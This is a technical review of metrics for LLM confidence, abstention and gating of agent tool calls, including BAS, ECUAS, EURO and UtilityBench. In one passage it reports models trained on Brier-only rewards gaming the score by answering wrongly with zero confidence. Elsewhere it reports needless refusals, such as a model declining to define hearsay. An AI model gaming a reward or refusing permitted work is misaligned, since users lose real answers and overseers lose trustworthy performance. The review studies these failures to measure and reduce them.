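All twelve models score below zero on SimpleQA and above zero on MedQA. Most of the positive MedQA scores come from accuracy alone, although the paper takes them as evidence that the confidences support reliable decisions. The confidences add at most 0.05 for six of the models, which is about as much as the reported margins of error, and about 0.10 for Mistral Large. They are most clearly useful on AIME, where they add 0.15 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for GPT-oss-120b.

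The paper also finds that more accurate models tend to have a higher BAS. This is partly because the figure in brackets rises with accuracy even when the confidence carries no information about individual answers.

BAS can separate models that other metrics rate alike, such as Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium. On SimpleQA, their ECE is 68.1% and 68.8%, their AURC is 0.75 and 0.74, and their accuracy is 19.4% and 20.2%, but their BAS is −2.97 and −1.26. Llama gives many more of its wrong answers a confidence very close to 1. BAS caps confidence at 0.9999, where a wrong answer loses 8.2 points, compared with 1.4 at 0.9. Raising the confidence of a quarter of all answers from 0.9 to the cap would produce the gap in BAS if those answers were all wrong, but it would add only 2.5 percentage points to the ECE.

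How a model is asked for its confidence also has a large effect. The researchers asked five of the models for three candidate answers with probabilities that sum to 1, and used the most likely one. Llama's BAS rose from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.86 to −0.42, though all five models still scored below zero. Accuracy and AURC hardly changed, so the improvement came from lower confidences rather than better answers or a better ranking.

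### What recalibration gains

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues also recalibrated the five models' original confidences on SimpleQA. They fitted a non-decreasing curve (isotonic regression) on 1,000 labelled questions and tested it on another 1,000. The last column of the table uses each model's accuracy in the main experiment.

| Model | BAS before | BAS after | BAS from stating the overall accuracy |
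|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120b | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |

Recalibration cut Llama's ECE from 68.1% to 1.5%, which is nearly perfect calibration, and raised its BAS by almost 3 points. But users could have avoided the earlier loss of 2.97 by ignoring the model. Giving every answer a confidence of 19.4%, the base rate, would score 0.194 + 0.806 × ln 0.806, or about 0.020. The recalibrated confidences score 0.004 more, which is less than the margin of error of 0.007.

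A score that separated Llama's right answers perfectly from its wrong ones would reach 0.194. The recalibrated score therefore achieves about 2% of the possible gain over the base rate. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of two answers, so it couldn't fix Llama's poor ordering. The AURC was 0.75, and a random order would give about 0.81, the model's error rate.

The results are similar for Grok-3 Mini and Phi-4. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss-120b appear to do slightly worse than the base rate, but their ECE before recalibration differs between the paper's two experiments, so their accuracy may differ too.

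The paper also reports that 50 to 100 labelled answers are enough to bring GPT-oss-120b close to its best BAS, which is about zero, the same as always abstaining. The model scores −0.072 with 10 labels and zero with 50, so the system mainly learns from the extra labels to stop accepting answers.

For the same reason, the gap between Llama and Mistral Medium matters to someone who takes the stated confidences literally, but a company that recalibrates first should expect similar results from both models, since their accuracy and AURC are almost equal. Estienne and colleagues likewise warn that ECUAS may be unsuitable for users who plan to set their threshold from data and don't need probabilities.

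### ECUAS results on TriviaQA

Estienne and colleagues compared three sources of confidence: the probability of the answer's full token sequence, P(True), and a figure the model writes next to its answer. They used 455 TriviaQA questions. On 256 of them, every system's answer matched a reference answer exactly, and the researchers graded the answers to the other 199 by hand. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Lower is better in every column except AUROC.

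| Confidence | Error rate | ECE | AUROC | Brier | AURC | ECUAS_0 | ECUAS_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.855 | 0.057 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| P(True) | 0.064 | 0.053 | 0.813 | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
| Written figure | 0.059 | 0.049 | 0.743 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

Sequence probability has the best AUROC, AURC and ECUAS_0. P(True) has the best Brier score, and the written figure has the best error rate, ECE and ECUAS_1. Each method got fewer than 30 questions wrong, so the small differences mean little, but the differences in ECUAS_0 are large. Giving every answer the same score, equal to the overall accuracy, would result in an ECUAS_0 of about 0.24. P(True) and the written figure are worse than this constant score on ECUAS_0, while all three methods are slightly better than it on ECUAS_1.

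For other models, a different uncertainty score does best. On Ministral-3-8B, P(True) has a much better ECUAS_0 than sequence probability (0.430 against 0.584), although their AUROCs are similar (0.895 and 0.880). The difference in ECUAS_0 is mostly due to calibration, as P(True) has an ECE of 0.063 and sequence probability has an ECE of 0.306.

Sequence probability has a weakness in principle because it is the probability of one exact wording, and a user wants to know whether the meaning is right. Estienne and colleagues prove that the best decision depends on the total probability of all answers with the same meaning. Their proof explains why earlier experiments found that grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, gives better uncertainty scores.

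### Why AUROC cannot rank systems with different answers

The written figure needs a different prompt, which changed some of Gemini's answers, as the error rates show. Its AUROC is therefore not comparable with the other two. AUROC compares a system's right answers with its own wrong ones, so if two systems give different answers, they have different errors to detect, and one system's errors may be easier to detect. Estienne and colleagues liken this to comparing AUROCs from two different datasets. They give the same warning about ECE and about the Brier score and log loss of the confidence.

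The ten-answer example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Its four wrong answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose a new version of the model assigns the same confidences but corrects the answers at 0.4 and 0.3.

| Version | Correct | AUROC | Brier | BAS | ECUAS_1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Two errors corrected | 8 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.43 |

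No user is worse off with the new version, and users with a threshold of 0.4 or less are better off. Yet its AUROC falls to chance, because the two errors that were easiest to detect are gone. The Brier score also gets worse, because the newly correct answers have low confidence. BAS and ECUAS_1 improve because they include a reward for the additional correct answers.

When two uncertainty scores rate the same answers, ECUAS_1 ranks them exactly as the Brier score does, because the error rate that ECUAS_1 adds is the same for both.

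### Confidences close to 1

A single wrong answer with a confidence of exactly 1 would make BAS minus infinity. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues prevent this by cutting confidences off at 0.9999, which they chose for numerical stability. The cutoff is also equivalent to assuming that users with a higher threshold never accept an answer. For a user whose threshold is 0.9999, one error cancels the gains from 9,999 correct answers.

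Very few real users are that cautious. Only 1% of the assumed users have thresholds above 0.99, but they account for 56% of the 8.2 points lost by a wrong answer at the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 0.99 would reduce the maximum loss to 3.6 points, and raising it to 0.99999 would increase the loss to 10.5. GPT-4o's BAS of −5.06 on AIME therefore depends partly on the choice of cutoff. Such scores would be easier to interpret if evaluators based the cutoff on the most cautious user they have in mind.

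Grading errors are also a problem at these confidences. If the grader marks a correct answer at the cutoff as wrong, that answer scores −8.2 instead of +1. Estienne and colleagues graded their TriviaQA answers a second time with an automatic procedure, which looked for an exact match and used Gemini 3 Flash when there was none. For Gemini 2.5 Pro with written confidences, the automatic procedure marked 7.3% of answers wrong and human graders marked 3.7%. ECUAS_0 was 0.465 with the automatic grades and 0.185 with the human ones, a difference of almost 8 points for each additional answer marked wrong. This difference changed which confidence method came first for this model.

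### Choosing the weights

Every metric in this table is an average of U_t, or 1 minus such an average. They differ in how much weight they give to cautious users.

| Metric | Weight on U_t | Share of weight above t = 0.5 | Share of weight above t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECUAS_1 | 2(1 − t) | 25% | 1% |
| BAS and ECUAS_0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| BAS, "risk-aware" version | 2t | 75% | 19% |
| BAS, "safety-critical" version | 3t² | 88% | 27% |

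The two groups disagree about when to use the even weighting. Estienne and colleagues recommend ECUAS_0, the most cautious metric in their family, when accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues use the same weighting as a general-purpose default and offer 3t² for safety-critical settings. They tried all three versions of BAS on DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o. The models' ranking on each question set stayed the same, but GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61.

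A help desk whose plausible thresholds run from 0.5 to 0.9 can average U_t over that range alone, since none of these weights suits it. A wrong answer can then lose at most about 3 points, so no arbitrary cutoff is needed. In the ten-answer example, this average is 0.12 for the graded score and 0.30 for the two-level score. The corresponding BAS values, 0.30 and 0.36, are much closer together.

The weights also matter when developers use these metrics as training rewards. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models with different rewards for an answer and its stated confidence in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. When the reward was the Brier score or log loss alone, accuracy fell to almost zero, since a model can get a perfect score by answering wrongly with a confidence of 0. Averages of U_t avoid this problem because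 an honest model's expected reward never falls as its answers become more likely to be right. For BAS, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which rises from 0 to 1 as p does.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* shows that a bonus for correctness can be combined with any bounded proper scoring rule if the bonus is large enough. BAS has the right incentive even though its penalty is unbounded, but training with it sometimes gave lower accuracy than rewarding correctness alone. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four datasets, and the two rewards gave nearly the same accuracy on three of them. On the fourth, DeepMath-103K, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy on the easiest group of questions was 33% with the BAS reward, 53% with correctness alone and 51% with correctness minus the Brier score.

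## Deciding whether to run an agent's tool call

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it act as well as write. The usual method is function calling. The prompt lists functions the model may use, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and the model writes a call with the function's name and arguments. The software then runs the call. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, point out that a wrong call can do irreversible damage, for example by transferring money or deleting data. If a confidence score is available before the call runs, the software can use it to decide whether to block the call.

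### Four payoffs and one threshold

The rule for answers gave every abstention the same payoff of 0. For tool calls it helps to start with four payoffs, because a call can be right or wrong and the software can run it or block it. Write r₊ and r₋ for the payoffs from running a right and a wrong call, and b₊ and b₋ for those from blocking them. If the call is right with probability p, running it is better on average when

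p r₊ + (1 − p) r₋ > p b₊ + (1 − p) b₋.

Only two differences matter. G = r₊ − b₊ is the gain from running a right call instead of blocking it, and H = b₋ − r₋ is the harm avoided by blocking a wrong one. Rearranging gives the threshold

t = H/(G + H).

*The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the four payoffs reduce to one parameter, the error penalty L = t/(1 − t) = H/G.

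Suppose a correct automatic refund saves a shop $4 and a wrong one costs it $46. Blocking the refund costs $1 either way because an employee has to take over. Compared with blocking, issuing a correct refund is $5 better (G) and issuing a wrong one is $45 worse (H). The ratio L = H/G is therefore 9, so the agent should issue a refund only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. A wrong order lookup does almost no harm, so the same agent needs a much lower threshold for lookups.

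The average payoff per proposed call is

A b₊ + (1 − A) b₋ + G U_t,

where A is the share of proposed calls that are right. The score can't change the first two terms, so for a fixed set of calls the average payoff ranks scores exactly as U_t does.

### Expected tool-calling utility and MICE

Expected tool-calling utility, a metric from 2025, applies this reasoning to a whole agent. It measures the payoff when the agent uses a confidence score to decide whether to run each tool call. The metric was proposed alongside MICE, a family of model-internal confidence estimators.

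A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and only the last one produces the output. MICE also decodes a draft output from every earlier layer. It uses a second language model to measure how similar each draft is to the final call, and trains a classifier to predict from these similarities whether the call is right.

The comparisons make MICE slow. Subramani and colleagues estimate that a query with MICE takes 40 to 50 times as long as plain generation, assuming the agent's model is the same size as the one making the comparisons. The ratio should be lower for an agent with a larger model.

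### How well cheaper scores work

For function calls, token probabilities seem to be about as informative as asking the model repeatedly. Ye and colleagues tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a set of requests with known correct calls. Across four kinds of request combined, the probability of the whole call had an average AUROC of 0.76, and semantic entropy over ten samples had 0.72. Adapting both methods to the structure of function calls raised these scores to 0.78 and 0.74.

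Sampling adds little because the format of a call leaves the model few choices. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on ordinary factual questions. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B added an argument that the request didn't call for, and the samples contained the same mistake. The probabilities were still slightly lower at a few tokens, including the one where the error began.

Scoring a call by the probability of its least likely token gave better calibration than using the probability of the whole call, but ranked calls less well, with an AUROC of 0.72. A company with labelled calls can correct the calibration of the whole-call probability and keep its better ranking.

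Blocking the least certain 30% of outputs raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on requests that need several calls and offer some irrelevant functions. That blocks about 11 wrong outputs and 19 right ones per 100. It is better than running everything only if L is above about 1.7, and if L is above about 6, blocking everything is better still. The shop's refunds have L = 9, so 86% accuracy would not be enough to justify running them.

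Training a classifier on several signals can improve the decision further. In *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026) have the model generate the same call two to five times and extract features from the text, the token probabilities and the model's internal state. They then use a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to decide whether to run the call. Their metric is equivalent to U_t at t = 0.5.

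On APIGen, a set of synthetic function-calling tasks, the filter raised the score of a small Llama model from 0.342 to 0.541. The model was right on 67% of the tasks when it proposed a call every time, so a perfect filter would have scored 0.671. This filter achieved about 60% of the possible gain. Using only features from the text, it scored 0.453. Adding token probabilities raised the score to 0.532, and adding the model's internal state raised it by only another 0.009.

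Broecker and colleagues chose the filter's cutoff to maximize this one metric, so a user with a different penalty would have to choose it again. Like semantic entropy, the filter misses errors that the model repeats. One agent, asked to average a list of decimal numbers, passed a list of whole numbers in all five attempts, and the filter rated the call as reliable because the attempts agreed. The filter can also rate a correct call as unreliable when the model writes the same formula in different ways.

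### EURO and its scale

Subramani and colleagues wanted a metric that depends on the payoffs but always lies between 0 and 1. They call it EURO, for expected utility renormalized by the oracle. The oracle is a perfect policy that runs every right call and blocks every wrong one, and it scores 1. A policy that does the reverse scores 0. Let c be the share of calls that are right and run, and b the share that are wrong and blocked. Then

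EURO(t) = [(1 − t)c + tb] / [(1 − t)A + t(1 − A)].

The numerator values each good decision by what it gains over the bad one, after scaling so that G + H = 1. The denominator is the same sum for the perfect policy. Since the numerator falls short of the denominator by exactly the decision cost C_t,

EURO(t) = 1 − C_t / [(1 − t)A + t(1 − A)].

AUC-EURO is the area under the curve of EURO against t, or the average over all thresholds. When half the calls are right, A = 0.5 and the denominator is 0.5 at every threshold. EURO is then 1 − 2C_t. The Brier score is the average of 2C_t over t, so

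AUC-EURO = 1 − Brier score.

An example in the paper confirms this. A constant estimator gives every output a confidence of 0.5 when half of them are right. Its Brier score is 0.5² = 0.25, and its published AUC-EURO is 0.75. A second estimator is far more useful, giving 0.75 to every right output and 0.25 to every wrong one, but its ECE is worse, at 0.25 compared with 0 for the constant estimator. AUC-EURO correctly ranks the second estimator as better, with a score of 0.94, but so does the Brier score, at 0.0625.

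Subramani and colleagues object that the Brier score ignores how risky a task is. EURO at a chosen t accounts for the risk, but averaging it over every t discards that advantage. AUC-EURO is also a weighted average of decision costs, with weights that depend on the agent's accuracy. If 80% of calls are right, thresholds near 1 get four times the weight of thresholds near 0, and if 20% are right, the ratio is reversed. This does no harm when two scores rate the same calls, which is the comparison the metric was designed for. But if two agents differ in accuracy, the metric weights the thresholds differently for each, as if the agents had different populations of users.

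High EURO values can also be misleading when errors are expensive. Blocking every call gives c = 0 and b = 1 − A, so at 50% accuracy its EURO is simply t. At t = 0.9, an agent that never does anything scores 0.9. More generally, at this accuracy

EURO(t) = t + 2(1 − t)U_t,

which at t = 0.9 is 0.9 + 0.2U_t. Everything between doing nothing and making every decision perfectly has to fit between 0.9 and 1. The paper accepts this, arguing that a cautious estimator deserves a lot of credit on a risky task. But a reader who sees 0.9 may not realize that the agent is useless.

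The ten-answer example shows the same compression at an accuracy of 60%. At t = 0.9, the graded score has a EURO of 0.71, always blocking has 0.86 and the two-level score has 0.93. The corresponding utilities are −0.6, 0 and 0.3. EURO ranks the three options correctly, but only the utilities make it immediately clear that the graded score is worse than doing nothing.

### Activation probes on tool calls

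ACUTE, the estimator that accompanies the metric, is similar to MICE but needs less computation. It uses the model's activations, the numbers inside each layer, while the model writes its output. One version averages them over the output at a single layer, and others compress each layer's activations into a few features. A random forest then predicts whether the output is right. The forest added less than a ten-thousandth of a second for a model that took about 16 seconds to generate a call.

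The baselines use labelled examples to recalibrate the raw confidence, which is the product of all token probabilities. One baseline, kernel regression, averages the accuracy of training examples with similar raw confidence. The table gives averages over six open models. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on how answers are grouped.

| Estimator | Tool calls: calibration error | Tool calls: AUC-EURO | Summaries: calibration error | Summaries: AUC-EURO |
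|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.66 |
| Kernel regression | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| ACUTE, middle layer | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| ACUTE, late layer | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

On the APIGen tool calls, the baseline is better calibrated but the probes are more useful. In an extra test in the paper, an estimator that gave every call the same confidence (the accuracy on the training set) had a calibration error of 0.001 and an AUC-EURO of 0.777. Kernel regression does hardly any better because its confidences lie close to that constant. The raw confidence separates right from wrong calls poorly, and recalibration can't add the missing information. The probes spread their confidences widely, which makes them slightly less accurate as probabilities but lets a threshold separate right calls from wrong ones.

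Results for Gemma 3 12B show where the gain occurs. Judging from the baselines' scores, about half of its calls were right, so we can calculate the value of ignoring the score. A user who ignores it runs every call when t is below 0.5 and blocks every call when t is above 0.5. The last column shows how much of the gap between that policy and a perfect one the late-layer probe closes.

| Range of t | No score | Recalibrated raw confidence | ACUTE, late layer | Share of possible gain |
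|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.902 | 41% |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.583 | 0.590 | 0.831 | 59% |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.833 | 0.834 | 0.874 | 24% |
| All | 0.750 | 0.752 | 0.869 | 48% |

The recalibration in this table is isotonic regression. The probe helps most at intermediate thresholds, where neither running every call nor blocking every call is a good policy. For cautious users, most of the probe's high score of 0.874 comes from blocking.

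The paper reports scores for the best layer in each third of the model, which can inflate the results if those layers were chosen using the test data. The versions that combine all layers don't require choosing one, and they score just as well, at 0.87 and 0.88. The probes also need few labels. On Gemma 3 12B, most versions did better with 25 labelled calls than the baselines did with 1,000.

It is less clear that the activations themselves are necessary. Every baseline recalibrates a single number, whereas Broecker and colleagues got most of their gain from several features of the text and token probabilities. These baselines may also be unusually weak, because Subramani and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all tokens, including those that only format the call, which they list as a limitation. Ye and colleagues found that dropping such tokens reduced the calibration error from 0.147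 to 0.091, though it barely changed the ranking. A comparison with richer token features would be valuable because a company that uses a closed model through an API usually can't read its activations.

### Why the probes don't help with summaries

The summaries come from SciTLDR, in which a model condenses a scientific abstract into one sentence. A summary counts as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word sequences shared with a reference, is at least 0.3. About 22% of summaries pass, according to the paper. Since few are likely to be correct, nearly every estimator blocks nearly every summary once the threshold t is above a third. Above two thirds, all the estimators score 0.92, the same as blocking every summary.

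That 0.92 corresponds to an accuracy of about 30% on the evaluation set. If accuracy on the training set was the 22% that the paper gives, a baseline that learned to predict 22% would be 8 points too low, which matches its calibration error of 0.08.

The low pass rate is only part of the explanation. At a ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.2, where about 60% of summaries pass, the best probe for Gemma 3 12B still scores only 0.76, against 0.75 for the recalibrated baselines. The label is probably also hard to predict. A good summary fails if it words the point differently from the reference, and the model's activations may carry little information about the wording someone else chose. Subramani and colleagues report statistically significant improvements on summaries for six of seven models, but a gain of about 0.01 would rarely change what a user should do.

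### Calls that are one step of many

All these tests treat a call as right or wrong by itself. In a longer task, its payoff depends on what the agent does next. *ToolGate* (2026) studies agents that answer questions about images and text with the help of tools. A gate can skip a proposed call, in which case the agent gets a fixed message and carries on. The ideal gate would compare

Pr(final answer correct | run) − Pr(final answer correct | skip).

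The value of a tool call depends on what the agent would do without it, so a doubtful search may be worth running if the agent would otherwise guess, and even a well-formed one is useless if the agent already has what it needs. The record of a task shows the outcome either with the call or without it, but not both. *ToolGate* therefore trains its gate on whether the call is likely to be decisive for the final answer, as a substitute for the call's actual value.

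*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate confidences for single calls don't give an accurate confidence for the whole task. Suppose a task takes ten calls, each of which is right in 95% of runs, and one wrong call ruins the result. If the errors are independent, 60% of runs succeed. If they all occur in the same runs, 95% succeed, and if no two ever occur together, only 50% do. A confidence of 0.95 for every call is calibrated in all three cases. Every call would therefore pass a threshold of 0.9, even though the task might succeed only half the time.

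In tests of four models on runs of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. Calibration also depends on the kind of tool. *The Confidence Dichotomy* finds that tools that retrieve evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident, so a company that fits its recalibration curve to one kind of tool should recheck it before using it for another.

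## UtilityBench and questions whose errors differ in cost

Questions, like tool calls, can differ in the cost of a mistake, but the benchmarks described earlier penalize every error equally. Suppose a test mixes trivia with drug doses, and a wrong answer costs 1 point on trivia and 10 on a dose. One model gets ten trivia questions wrong and another gets five doses wrong. Any single penalty favors the second model, although its errors cost 50 points and the first model's cost 10. A single penalty also sets the wrong threshold for answering. At L = 3, a model should answer when it is at least 75% sure, but the threshold should be 50% for trivia and 91% for doses.

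*UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own penalty. It was released in October 2026 and has 15,000 questions. Half have known answers and come from 17 existing test sets in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half come from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). A model should refuse these questions because they lack necessary details, rest on a false premise or have no agreed answer. Asking for the missing details or correcting the premise also counts as refusing.

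### Four payoffs and a threshold for each question

| | Model answers | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | +1 if right, −L if wrong | −C |
| Question to refuse | −L | +1 |

L now varies from question to question. C, the cost of a needless refusal, is the same for every question and equals 2 in the main results. Lei and colleagues reason that each needless refusal sends the user to customer support or another system with limited capacity. They prove that capping the number of such refusals is equivalent to assigning each one a fixed cost.

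For an answerable question, answering still earns p − L(1 − p) on average, but refusing now earns −C instead of 0. Answering is at least as good when p(1 + L) ≥ L − C, so the threshold is

t = (L − C)/(1 + L).

| L | t at C = 0 | t at C = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

At a threshold of 0, even a wild guess is at least as good as refusing. The median question in UtilityBench has L = 2, so a model that knew which questions were answerable should attempt about half of them, no matter how unsure it was.

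### Turning comparisons into costs

To set the costs, Lei and colleagues show a language model four questions at a time. The model picks the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least, assuming that an ordinary adult relies on the answer. These two choices give the order of five of the six pairs, all but the middle two. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found that three such judgments per item were as reliable as ten ratings when people judged the sentiment of words and phrases. UtilityBench has 18,750 sets of four, so each question appears in five sets on average. Two models judge each set, and additional models judge it if the first two disagree.

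A Bradley–Terry model then fits a number η to each question. It assumes that the odds of a judge ranking question i as more harmful than question j are exp(η_i − η_j). The cost is

L_i = 2 exp(η_i − median η).

Wrong answers in UtilityBench cost between 0.07 and 104.7, with a mean of 5.12. The cost is 18 for a question that judges would rank above the median one nine times out of ten. A wrong answer about treating hand tremors costs 14.56, and one about the body symmetry of an obscure organism costs 0.91.

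The formula uses agreement between judges to measure how much worse one error is than another, but the comparisons only show which error judges consider worse. For example, every judge would agree that losing $2 is worse than losing $1, so the formula would give a huge cost ratio even though the loss only doubles.

The median of 2 is also an assumption. Lei and colleagues base it on research suggesting that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Researchers who measure the burden of disease face the same problem when they ask the public which of two health states is better. As *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum* explains, they fix the scale with separate questions that compare the benefits of saving lives and preventing disease. *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* lists borrowing that scale from an international study as a limitation.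 UtilityBench has no equivalent questions. If the median were 1, a question with a cost of 10 would have a cost of 5, and its threshold would fall from 0.73 to 0.50.

### Agreement with human judges

Twenty-five master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparisons for 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between their costs and the models' was 0.71, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of this agreement could come from broad differences between sources, such as medical questions ranking above trivia, so Lei and colleagues shuffled the models' costs among questions of the same source and type 9,999 times. No shuffle reached 0.71. This shows that the agreement extends to individual questions within a source, but not how strong it is there. A rank correlation also compares only order, so it can't test whether one error costs nine times as much as another.

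People often disagree with each other on such tasks, which limits how well any model can match them. In *Quantification of Biodiversity from Historical Survey Text with LLM-based Best-Worst Scaling* (2025), people and models compared historical descriptions of how common animals were. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.39 and 0.40 for two pairs of people, and 0.46 between one person and DeepSeek-V3.

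Specialists might rank medical errors differently from students. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a clinician graded the severity of 20 facts for medical notes and agreed with the models' grades on 14. The clinician downgraded four of the seven that the models had called critical. The sample is small, but if models also exaggerate the most serious harms in UtilityBench, its highest costs will be too high.

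Assigning one cost to each question also treats all wrong answers to it alike, so a dose that is 5% too high loses as many points as one that is ten times too high. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) instead grades the severity of each response. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both had an error rate of 58.6%, but DeepSeek's number of errors fell more slowly as severity rose. That measure is fragile, since merging some of the severity levels changed the ranking of models considerably.

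### UtilityAUC on four questions

UtilityAUC measures whether a system's confidence scores rank its most valuable responses first. The calculation starts with every question refused. It then restores the system's responses one at a time, from highest confidence to lowest, and records the average payoff after each step. The example uses C = 2.

| Confidence | Question | L | Response | Payoff | Payoff from refusing | Gain |
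|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Trivia | 1 | Right answer | +1 | −2 | +3 |
| 0.8 | Drug dose | 10 | Wrong answer | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| 0.6 | False premise | 4 | Answer | −4 | +1 | −5 |
| 0.1 | Missing details | 2 | Refusal | +1 | +1 | 0 |

Refusing everything gives an average payoff of (−2 − 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = −0.5. Restoring the trivia answer adds 3/4 and brings the average to 0.25. The wrong dose lowers it to −1.75 and the false-premise answer lowers it to −3, where it stays because the last response was a refusal anyway. Straight lines join these five points, and the area under them is

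¼ × (−0.125 − 0.75 − 2.375 − 3) = −1.5625.

The final step rescales the area so that the best possible system scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The best system handles every question correctly and ranks the two answerable ones first, for an area of 0.625. The worst makes its most expensive mistakes first, for an area of −3.3125. (It refuses the trivia question, since at L = 1 a wrong answer would lose less than a refusal.) The example system scores

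(−1.5625 + 3.3125)/(0.625 + 3.3125) = 0.44.

If the model had been less confident in its dose answer than in its false-premise answer, it would have scored 0.49. Its accuracy and AURC would have been the same, because both metrics count the two errors equally. Refusing all four questions would have scored 0.71.

Like AURC, UtilityAUC depends only on the order of the scores and averages over every level of coverage. An operator therefore can't use it to determine whether the confidences would work with the thresholds derived above.

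### Results for 20 models

Lei and colleagues tested 20 models without tools and with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. They prompted each model to answer only if it had enough information and was confident. The table shows six of the 20.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Refusals on questions to refuse | Share of all questions answered | UtilityAUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
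| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.72% | 91.88% | 42.71% | 0.8232 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.91% | 86.55% | 51.87% | 0.8132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70.03% | 81.88% | 53.05% | 0.7786 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 60.95% | 87.97% | 47.47% | 0.7573 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.97% | 62.44% | 67.44% | 0.7298 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 59.79% | 59.49% | 65.56% | 0.6352 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest accuracy on answerable questions but ranks 14th on UtilityAUC. The published rates imply that 30% of its responses were costly errors, compared with 12% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Most of Sol's errors were answers to questions it should have refused. Gemini was more cautious and needlessly refused 11% of all questions, while Sol needlessly refused 1%. In one case, Gemini declined to give the standard legal definition of hearsay, which Sol gave correctly.

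This table doesn't use confidence scores. Lei and colleagues give every answer a score of 1 and every refusal a score of 0, partly because they could not get internal confidences for most of these models. All the answers then tie, so the curve runs in a straight line from the payoff of refusing everything to the model's own average payoff, and then stays flat. Its area is

(r/2)B + (1 − r/2)V,

where r is the share of questions answered, B is the payoff from refusing everything (−0.5 here) and V is the model's average payoff. The main ranking therefore reflects how well each model chooses between answering and refusing, and how accurate its answers are. It carries no information about how well an uncertainty score ranks those answers.

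The formula also shows how much the varying costs affect the ranking. If every error had the average cost of 5.12, the ranking would have a correlation of about 0.95 with the published one, and the top three models would be the same. Sol would fall from 14th to 19th, so the varying costs help it. Gemini 3.6 Flash leads Sol mainly because it makes fewer errors, and it would also lead on a benchmark with the same payoffs for refusals and any fixed penalty for errors.

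The published table has no row for a system that refuses everything. The median and mean of the costs imply that such a system would score at least 0.70, which is higher than the scores of three of the 20 models. If the costs roughly follow a log-normal distribution, it would score about 0.79, and only the three Gemini models would clearly beat it. It would score this high because the bottom of the scale is a system that makes the costliest possible mistake on every question. A UtilityAUC of 0.73 may therefore mean that a user would do better without the model.

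### Reasoning, prompts and confidence scores

Letting the four tested models reason before answering raised their accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 points, but it also made them answer more of the questions they should have refused. GPT-5.6 Luna's UtilityAUC rose from 0.699 to 0.732, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Plus barely changed, and MiMo V2.5 fell from 0.748 to 0.691. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the versions they were built from.

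The choice of prompt made a larger difference. In the next table, the cautious prompt is the one from the main test. The harm prompt instructs the model to first assess the consequences of a wrong answer, then be helpful if they are minor and cautious if they are serious.

| Model | No extra prompt | Cautious prompt | Harm prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.606 | 0.727 | 0.749 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.663 | 0.768 | 0.666 |
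| MiMo V2.5 | 0.621 | 0.748 | 0.724 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.630 | 0.699 | 0.642 |

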